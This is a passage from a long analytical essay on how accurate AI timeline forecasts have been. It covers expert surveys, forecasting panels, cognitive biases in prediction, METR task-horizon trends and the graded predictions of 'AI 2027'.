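The headline dates also depend on how the researchers combine the answers. They fit a probability curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose half the respondents are certain that human-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2040 and the other half are certain it won't arrive until 2100. The average reaches 50% in 2040, which half of them think is sixty years too early. In 2016 the averaged curve gave full automation of labor a 50% chance within 122 years, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years.

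In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 survey data. He is very confident that reports of the survey should show the range of answers, and moderately confident that they should combine the questions about tasks and occupations. Both recommendations seem sensible. A report that quotes only 2042 gives the more striking half of the result and omits 2098.

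### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey from April and May 2026. It counts a system as AGI only if the system does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

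The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' date seems to have moved earlier. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050, though under a different definition.

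Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can take part, predict much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. The median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. This weaker system must pass a less demanding Turing test and two academic tests, and play an old video game.

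In 2020 the Metaculus median for the harder question was still decades away. By early 2023 it had moved to the early 2030s, and it has changed little since. The median for the easier question was about 2026 in early 2023 and has since moved roughly two years later. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters have become more pessimistic about AI in general. One system has to pass all four tests, so a single neglected test, such as the video game, can delay the date.

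The definitions cannot explain why Metaculus expects general AI about 18 years before the institute's experts do. Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car, while the institute leaves out physical work, but passing Metaculus's four tests is much easier than beating top professionals in every office job, as the institute requires. People who choose to answer AI questions on Metaculus also probably expect faster progress than the average expert. Recent short-range results somewhat favor the earlier dates. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected too little.

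### Does GPT-6 Astra count?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. OpenAI also said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with its standard software for comparing models. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejected the idea that it was.

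More test results would not settle this argument, because the two sides could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By that standard, a perfect score on puzzle games is only indirect evidence. Astra clearly does not meet AI Impacts' definition ("every task") or Simon's ("any work a man can do"), because both include plumbing and nursing.

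The answer is different under looser definitions of AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the article doesn't show that it is representative, but the poll suggests that a substantial minority of researchers would already call some forecasts of AGI fulfilled.

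The table shows what would happen to earlier forecasts if everyone agreed to count Astra as human-level machine intelligence, ignoring the forecasters' own definitions.

| Forecast | Date given | Timing error if Astra counts |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | 1985 | 41 years too early |
| Michie's median respondent, 1972 | 2022 | 4 years too early |
| Müller and Bostrom's median respondent, 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 | 14–24 years too late |
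| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 2061 | 35 years too late |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | 2042 | 16 years too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050 | 24 years too late |
| Metaculus, first general AI system, July 2026 | 2032 | 6 years too late |

If Astra doesn't count, the errors in the first two forecasts are still growing and the other five forecasts are pending. Simon was wrong whether or not it counts, but the surveys could look far too cautious if it does and reasonable if it doesn't. Most of the recent dates are also medians, so an early arrival would not by itself prove them wrong. In the 2023 survey, for example, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

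## Why do forecasters get the date wrong?

Forecasters usually predict too early a date when they overlook something a technology needs, trust their own plans too much or extrapolate the wrong quantity. Underestimating exponential growth makes their dates too late. Psychologists have demonstrated several of these mistakes in experiments, but mostly with students making quick estimates or predicting when they would finish their coursework. Nobody has measured how much each mistake contributes to forecasts that are wrong by several decades.

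### Hidden prerequisites

A technology that needs several things arrives only when the last of them is ready, so a forecaster who overlooks one will tend to predict too early a date. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, note that some large construction projects rely on new technologies that turn out to be much more complex than their advocates expected. Worm emulation was missing data on how each neuron responds. The need for this data looks obvious now, partly because of hindsight bias.

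A forecaster who knows every prerequisite for a technology can still get the date wrong by judging them one at a time. Suppose there are five independent prerequisites, each 80% likely to be ready by 2040. Each will probably be ready by then, but the chance that all five will be is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For a 50% chance, each would have to be about 87% likely.

The chance that all five prerequisites are ready by 2040 is higher than 33% if they are positively correlated. They often are, because prerequisites tend to depend on the same things, such as funding or better software. Suppose funding is equally likely to be good or bad, and each prerequisite is 95% likely to be ready by 2040 if funding is good and 65% likely if it is bad. Each has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵)/2, or 44%. With perfect correlation, either all of them are ready or none are,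 and the chance is 80%.

| Number of prerequisites | Independent | Shared funding | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 44% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 31% | 80% |

Negative correlation, for example because two research programs compete for the same scientists, can push the chance below the independent figure.

The effect on dates can be large. Suppose a forecast starts in 2026 and gives each of five independent prerequisites an 80% chance of being completed by 2040, with a constant yearly chance until it is completed. Each prerequisite then has a median completion date of 2032, but the median date for completing all five is about 2044.

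Forecasters who multiply probabilities can also predict too late a date, because they assume there is only one route. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. Some supposed prerequisites also turn out to be unnecessary. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, so a forecaster who assumed that researchers first had to understand how grandmasters think would have been too pessimistic.

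### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In 1957, for example, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open in 1963, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973. Large projects are imperfect evidence of the fallacy, though, because their promoters may give optimistic dates on purpose to win approval.

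Students have less reason to do that. Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They asked each student for a best estimate of when the thesis would be ready, and for the dates if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the students handed in their theses.

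| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimates. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger. The estimates were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (a correlation of 0.77).

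In another of the studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% about past experience and 3% about possible problems. In a further experiment, reminding students of their past work made no difference by itself. The bias disappeared only when they also had to describe how the new assignment could take as long as their earlier ones. Their predictions were still as far off as before, but were now about equally likely to be too early or too late. Working in a group doesn't seem to help either. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies in which Buehler's team followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more optimistic than individuals.

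People predicting when someone else would finish a task guessed too late. Students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8, while observers who had read about them predicted 8.5. The observers were no more accurate overall than the students.

The planning fallacy is therefore a good explanation for the dates people give for their own projects, such as Markram's for a simulated human brain and Dalrymple's for the worm. It is a much weaker explanation for Turing's prediction or for a survey of thousands of researchers, most of whom are not trying to build human-level machine intelligence themselves. Adding 64% to a technology forecast would also be a mistake, because the students knew how to write a thesis, whereas Dalrymple was trying to do something nobody knew how to do.

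### Trends in the wrong quantity

Forecasters who want to know what machines will be able to do often extrapolate a proxy that is easier to measure, such as computing power. The proxy may continue to grow as predicted while the machines' abilities lag behind.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a very early case. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

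Vinge and Kurzweil modeled their forecasts on the growth of computer chips instead of coal. In 1983 Vinge argued that we could be more certain that superhuman intelligence would arrive than of how it would, and he called the details "not important". But they matter for the date, because without them nobody can tell what is needed besides faster chips. Kurzweil has a good answer to the objection that every technology eventually levels off, which is that a new one takes over and the overall trend continues. This defends the trend in computing power, but it doesn't show how much computing power intelligence needs or what else it needs.

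Forecasts based on a proxy such as computing power give dates that are too early when the proxy is necessary but not sufficient. The computers Moravec predicted arrived ahead of schedule, for example, but mind uploading did not follow. The dates are too late when people find a way to do more with less of the proxy. The 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a brain at the electrical level would take 10²² calculations per second. No publicly ranked supercomputer was close to that speed in 2025, when GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test.

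### Dreyfus and the first step

Even success at the right kind of task may not lead toward the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this objection to AI research in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND. The programs of the time followed explicit rules, but Dreyfus argued that most human skill is unconscious know-how, which depends on a sense of what matters in a situation and can't be written down as rules. He later compared the researchers to someone climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber makes steady, measurable progress, but he can't use it to predict when he will arrive. Dreyfus eventually called this mistake the first-step fallacy. If he was right, extrapolating from the early programs would give dates that were too early by an unknown amount.

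Hubert Dreyfus was right that Simon's predictions would fail, but he did less well on chess. His 1965 paper mocked the chess programs of the day, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had never said computers would be unable to play chess.

Later progress refutes part of the objection, because early successes with neural networks led to broader abilities. These systems, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, went from recognizing images to translating, holding conversations and writing programs, and researchers reused many of the same methods at each stage. Some of the later tasks also need the unwritten background knowledge that Dreyfus thought AI programs could not capture.

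But the successes came after researchers had largely abandoned the approach Dreyfus attacked, and in 2007 he declared that he had won. Someone who had extrapolated the progress of rule-based programs would still have been tracking the wrong approach. The same doubt now applies to neural networks, and the researchers in the Cybernews poll who thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough were in effect repeating Dreyfus's objection. A useful check is whether progress carries over to tasks that nobody built or trained the system to do. If it does, the approach is more likely to lead to general intelligence, though progress could still stop before then.

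### Optimists and bold dates

People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it, and people who expect it soon have more reason to say so in public. Both effects make published dates earlier than those a typical researcher would give. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that using public statements instead of surveys moves the median date earlier by less than a decade, and that asking an especially optimistic group moves it earlier by around two decades.

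The larger estimate comes from comparing AGI researchers with other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* found that the two groups' median dates were 18 years apart, and that about 85% of AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. The share of AGI researchers in a sample of experts can therefore greatly change the sample's forecast.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five possible reasons for the smaller effect. One is that people prefer to state beliefs they think others don't share. Someone who expects human-level AI in two hundred years may feel this is hardly worth announcing.

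An 18-year gap between two groups doesn't show which of them is wrong. AGI researchers might be optimistic because optimists are more likely to choose the field, or because they know more about it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly describes the people who see the next generation of systems first as too optimistic, but also among the most accurate about recent progress. It suggests surveying AI researchers in general to reduce the selection effect, although they too chose to work on AI.

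Experts' short-range forecasts don't look especially optimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a survey of AI experts against milestones such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which AI achieved in the expected year. The experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six, usually by a little. Forecasts of single tasks a few years away may not have the same errors as forecasts of human-level AI, but these results are still evidence against adding two decades to every expert's date. AI Impacts also doubts that the Maes-Garreau law affects AI predictions much.

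### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of yearly figures, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the figure would be five years later. This series grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) recount that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

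The errors look smaller when measured in years. At that rate of growth, a quantity reaches a tenth of its final value 2.3 years before it reaches the full value. Someone whose five-year forecast was a tenth of the correct value was therefore 2.3 years too late. That is still a serious error, but expressing it in years makes it easier to compare with other timing errors.

More data can make people worse at extrapolating exponential growth. For *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 Dutch students three, five or seven points from the same curves. The students who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers thought this was because people look at the differences between neighboring numbers, which are smaller when the points are closer together. If so, someone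 who follows a technology through frequent small updates may notice its growth less than someone who checks it every few years.

Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objects that the participants in these early experiments were not necessarily wrong. Nobody had told them that the growth was exponential, and many curves fit five points. Those who expected growth to slow were making a different assumption, which is sometimes correct for real technologies.

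A 1983 experiment by the psychologist Gideon Keren avoided this problem. He told Canadian participants that the price of an object had risen from $0.61 to $3.00 in four yearly figures, that inflation was 70% a year, and that it would stay at 70%. He then asked for the price 13 years later. The right answer is

3.00 × 1.7¹³ ≈ $2,971

but the median answer was $20.70. The price would actually pass $20.70 in less than four years, so the median participant was more than nine years too late.

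The way growth is described also affects how much people underestimate it. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment about the spread of a disease in which one group was told that cases were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer for both groups was nearly a million cases, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second.

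This bias should affect intuitive forecasts, including many answers to expert surveys, but not forecasts from a fitted curve, because the computer does the multiplication. That may be one reason Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts showed no general tendency to be too late.

### Anchoring on the recent past

People also tend to assume that the future will resemble their recent experience. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research from 1962 on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the worst possible. Keren found something similar with prices when he repeated his experiment in Israel, where people had lived through high inflation. Jones points out that the Israelis consistently predicted prices above a simple quadratic curve, while the Canadians, who had known only low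 inflation, predicted prices below it.

Anchoring makes dates too late when progress is speeding up. The AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern. The forecast date for machines doing every task hardly changed until 2022, then moved 13 years earlier once respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. But a sensible forecaster would also have changed the date after seeing them, so the change doesn't prove bias. Anchoring makes dates too early after a temporary burst of growth, as it did for the telecom companies that kept using the internet's growth rate from 1995 and 1996.

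### Shifting definitions

Forecasters can also be thinking about different events. In an example from AI Impacts, Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if its abilities are different. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI would be able to do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Their dates could be decades apart without either being wrong. A survey that asked only for a year would not have revealed that they were answering different questions.

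The word "predict" is similarly ambiguous. One person gives the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another gives the year when it is almost certain.

A definition can also change after the forecast. Old forecasts will look too early if people demand more of "human-level" AI each time a machine passes a test, and too late if companies start using the term for less capable systems. Part of the timing error then comes from how the forecast is scored, and the only reliable protection is to write down in advance what would count as the forecast coming true.

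### Funding that follows expectations

A forecast can change when a technology arrives. Optimistic dates attract money, which speeds up research, but when those dates pass without success, funders may withdraw and slow the research down.

This happened to AI in the 1970s. Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and his 1973 report concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises. His main technical criticism was the "combinatorial explosion". The number of possibilities a program must search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so methods that worked on toy examples failed on realistic ones. Britain then cut its support for AI research, which survived at only a few universities. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA, a major funder, also cut back in the mid-1970s. The agency was disappointed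 with results in speech recognition, and Congress was pressing it to fund work with direct military use.

Funding returned in the early 1980s, when companies were buying expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) and Japan launched an ambitious national computing project. By the end of the decade, the market for specialized AI computers had collapsed and DARPA had cut its AI funding again. People in the field call the two funding slumps the AI winters.

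Changes in funding can shift the date a goal is reached. Suppose a goal needs 20 years of work at the current level of funding, and progress is proportional to money. If funding halves for ten years and then recovers, researchers do only five years' worth of work in that decade and finish five years late. If funding instead doubles after year 5, they do the remaining 15 years' work in seven and a half years and finish seven and a half years early. Forecasters who didn't expect the investment boom of the 2020s may therefore have given dates that were too late.

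It is unclear how much the AI winters delayed progress. Computers kept getting faster throughout, and the neural networks that eventually succeeded needed far more computing power than anyone had in the 1970s, so more generous funding might have made little difference to the date. Researchers would almost certainly have missed Simon's 1985 deadline even without the winters.

The cuts also show that bold forecasts can harm a field. Funders who had relied on Michie's more cautious survey, taken a year before Lighthill's report, would have had less reason to feel misled.

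### Is Amara's law true?

Roy Amara, a forecaster who led the Institute for the Future, is known for claiming that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. John Kay made nearly the same claim about people who extrapolate naively. If Amara's claim is true, we should expect forecasters to date a technology's first effects too early and its widespread effects too late.

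Forecasters may make both of Amara's errors because they are too excited at first and assume linear growth. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, but a forecaster expects it to rise by 10 a year. The forecast for year 3 is 31, while the real figure is 8. For year 10, the forecast is 101 and the real figure is 1,024.

As usually stated, though, the law is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts or how to measure an effect. People are also tempted to illustrate it with technologies that eventually succeeded. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation by 2000 was too optimistic in the short run and, so far, in the long run too.

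A fair test of Amara's law would start with a list of technologies that people were excited about when the forecasts were made, including those that later failed. For each one, researchers would need numerical forecasts of something measurable, such as users or sales, made in the same year for, say, 5 and 25 years ahead. If the law holds, most of the 5-year forecasts will be too high and most of the 25-year forecasts too low. If the errors have the same sign at both horizons, or no consistent sign, the law is wrong as a general rule.

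The existing evidence comes from studies with other purposes, and it doesn't support Amara's law very well. Farmer and Lafond's longest cost forecasts were slightly too optimistic, the opposite of what the law suggests. But those forecasts came from a formula, and Amara was describing human judgment. The internet fits the law only partly. Investors expected too much of it in 1999, but Forrester's 1995 forecast of the number of users in 1998 was far too low.

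## How well does extrapolating AI progress work?

Extrapolation has so far predicted the direction of AI progress correctly but its speed badly, usually underestimating it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a trend in task horizons in March 2025, and within a year the models were about a year ahead of it. Most experts and professional forecasters who relied on judgment also underestimated the speed of progress. The main exception is the scenario "AI 2027", which predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The size of the models' lead depends heavily on the test. On OpenAI's own research tasks, they do much worse than METR's trend would suggest.

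### How METR measures the task horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe METR's method, which has five steps:

1. METR put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.
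2. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks without such timings, researchers estimated the length.
3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the results automatically.
4. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
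5. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone, and the model may be much faster. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour 50% horizon succeeds at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

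### Testing the trend on the following year

In METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A year later, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The horizon had doubled 3.6 times, or about once every 102 days. The table shows what different doubling times would have predicted, starting from 60 minutes.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Predicted horizon after a year | Date for reaching 12 hours |
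|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, all models since 2019 | 3.4 hours | 12 months too late |
| 143 days | Kwa and colleagues, 2024 models only | 5.9 hours | 5 months too late |
| Four months | Several groups, April to June 2026 | 8 hours | 2 months too late |
| 89 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 17 hours | 1.5 months too early |

Only the first two rows are a real test. The other two doubling times performed better mostly because they were fitted after most or all of the year's results were in.

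A careful reader in 2025 could still have avoided more than half of the error, because Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend and that progress in 2024 and early 2025 might have been faster. But it is hard to know when to extrapolate from a recent burst of growth. Telecom companies were wrong to do so with internet traffic, whereas for AI the recent rate predicted progress better than the long-run trend.

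The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval that began at about 6 hours and, according to the newsletter Natural 20, extended to 98. In March 2026 METR corrected its modeling assumptions, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 3.4 hours predicted from a 207-day doubling time was still clearly too low, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the true doubling time was three months or four.

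### Forecasters who were too slow

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The best-known example comes from a 2021 contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than the forecasters expected, even though they were predicting less than four years ahead.

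The forecasters also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, but by much less (they predicted 57%, and the actual score was 67.5%). They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition systems could resist deliberate tampering, so forecasters don't underestimate every kind of AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had similar results. Participants predicted scores on three benchmarks and the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across these four questions, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and AI experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture,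 so general caution about technology doesn't explain the errors. In 2026 the institute said its current panel's median expert also seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress.

Progress can be hardest to predict on the most difficult tests. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them. Earlier models would all have scored close to zero, so a forecaster at the time had almost no trend to extrapolate. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43 problems. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including easier ones. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, a model could have scored 58%, so the errors cannot account for most of the rise.

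### The grading of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 49, and the scenario would end in about May 2029.

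One missed prediction concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems. According to a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and was predicted to reach 85% by the end of August 2025. It reached about 75%, a little over half of the expected gain.

Flaws in the test may have made that prediction nearly impossible to meet. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that, of 138 problems models often failed to solve, at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved everything correctly, without having seen the answers in training, might have scored only about 84%. The faulty checks don't explain why the best model was still at 75% in August, but they show that a forecast can fail because of the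 measure it uses.

The prediction for task horizons was off by much more. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that the fastest curve in the scenario's supporting forecast reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached 25 minutes, and no model that year came close to four hours.

### Epoch's index and Anthropic's unreleased models

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can keep rising after models reach the top score on any single test. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the index had grown by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

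Extrapolating from GPT-5 at 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score. A forecaster using the slower rate from before April 2024 would have predicted about 158 or 159. The test slightly favours the faster rate, because Epoch estimated it from data up to December 2025. Still, the same method failed to predict the 2024 acceleration but worked well for the next two years. The index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, too close to the predicted 15 to count as a break in the trend.

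In November 2026, by contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and measured improvement on the company's own version of Epoch's index. Allowing for other uncertainties, they thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

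In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Including unreleased internal models makes that view hard to defend. He also writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz estimates that the speedup is several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, even though that scenario's benchmark predictions for 2025 were too fast.

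There are good reasons not to rely too much on the 1.9 figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's caveats. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. METR also thought the acceleration could increase further if AI takes over more research tasks. For now, the evidence for a new change of speed is plausible but mostly private and comes from one company.

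### Business adoption

Companies have adopted AI much more slowly than its test scores have risen. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August 2026. In a McKinsey survey that month, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

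These figures are consistent with the capability trends, because a company may need to reorganize its work before it can benefit from a better model. But they show that a forecast of what AI can do is a poor guide to when most businesses will use it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) makes a similar point about METR's chart. The chart covers only tasks in programming and AI research, though some readers have treated it as a measure of how many jobs AI can replace.

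### OpenAI's own research tasks

The strongest recent challenge to METR's trend comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often its coding agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

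If the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's trend, starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every four months, would have reached 48 hours by October, more than 20 times as long.

The two horizons differ more in level than in growth. An increase from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months is a doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. But at the 80% level, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is almost no growth. These estimates are very rough because each curve is based on two figures and most of the horizons are outside the range of the data. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved.

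Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either "AI 2027" or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, and that the gap is widening. He blames benchmarks of tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, which leave out much of the messiness of real work.

He is probably right, but part of the gap in level may come from whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. A task that takes a newcomer 48 hours could therefore take someone who knows the project 3 to 10 hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, this difference explains most of the gap, though probably not all.

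METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports Naam's argument about messy work, acknowledging that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. But when Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for messiness on 16 factors, they found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

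METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

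### How much reliability does the job need?

A forecast date also depends on how often the AI has to succeed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Success then falls by half each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

p = 2^(−t/h)

A model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about 1/69 as long. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes.

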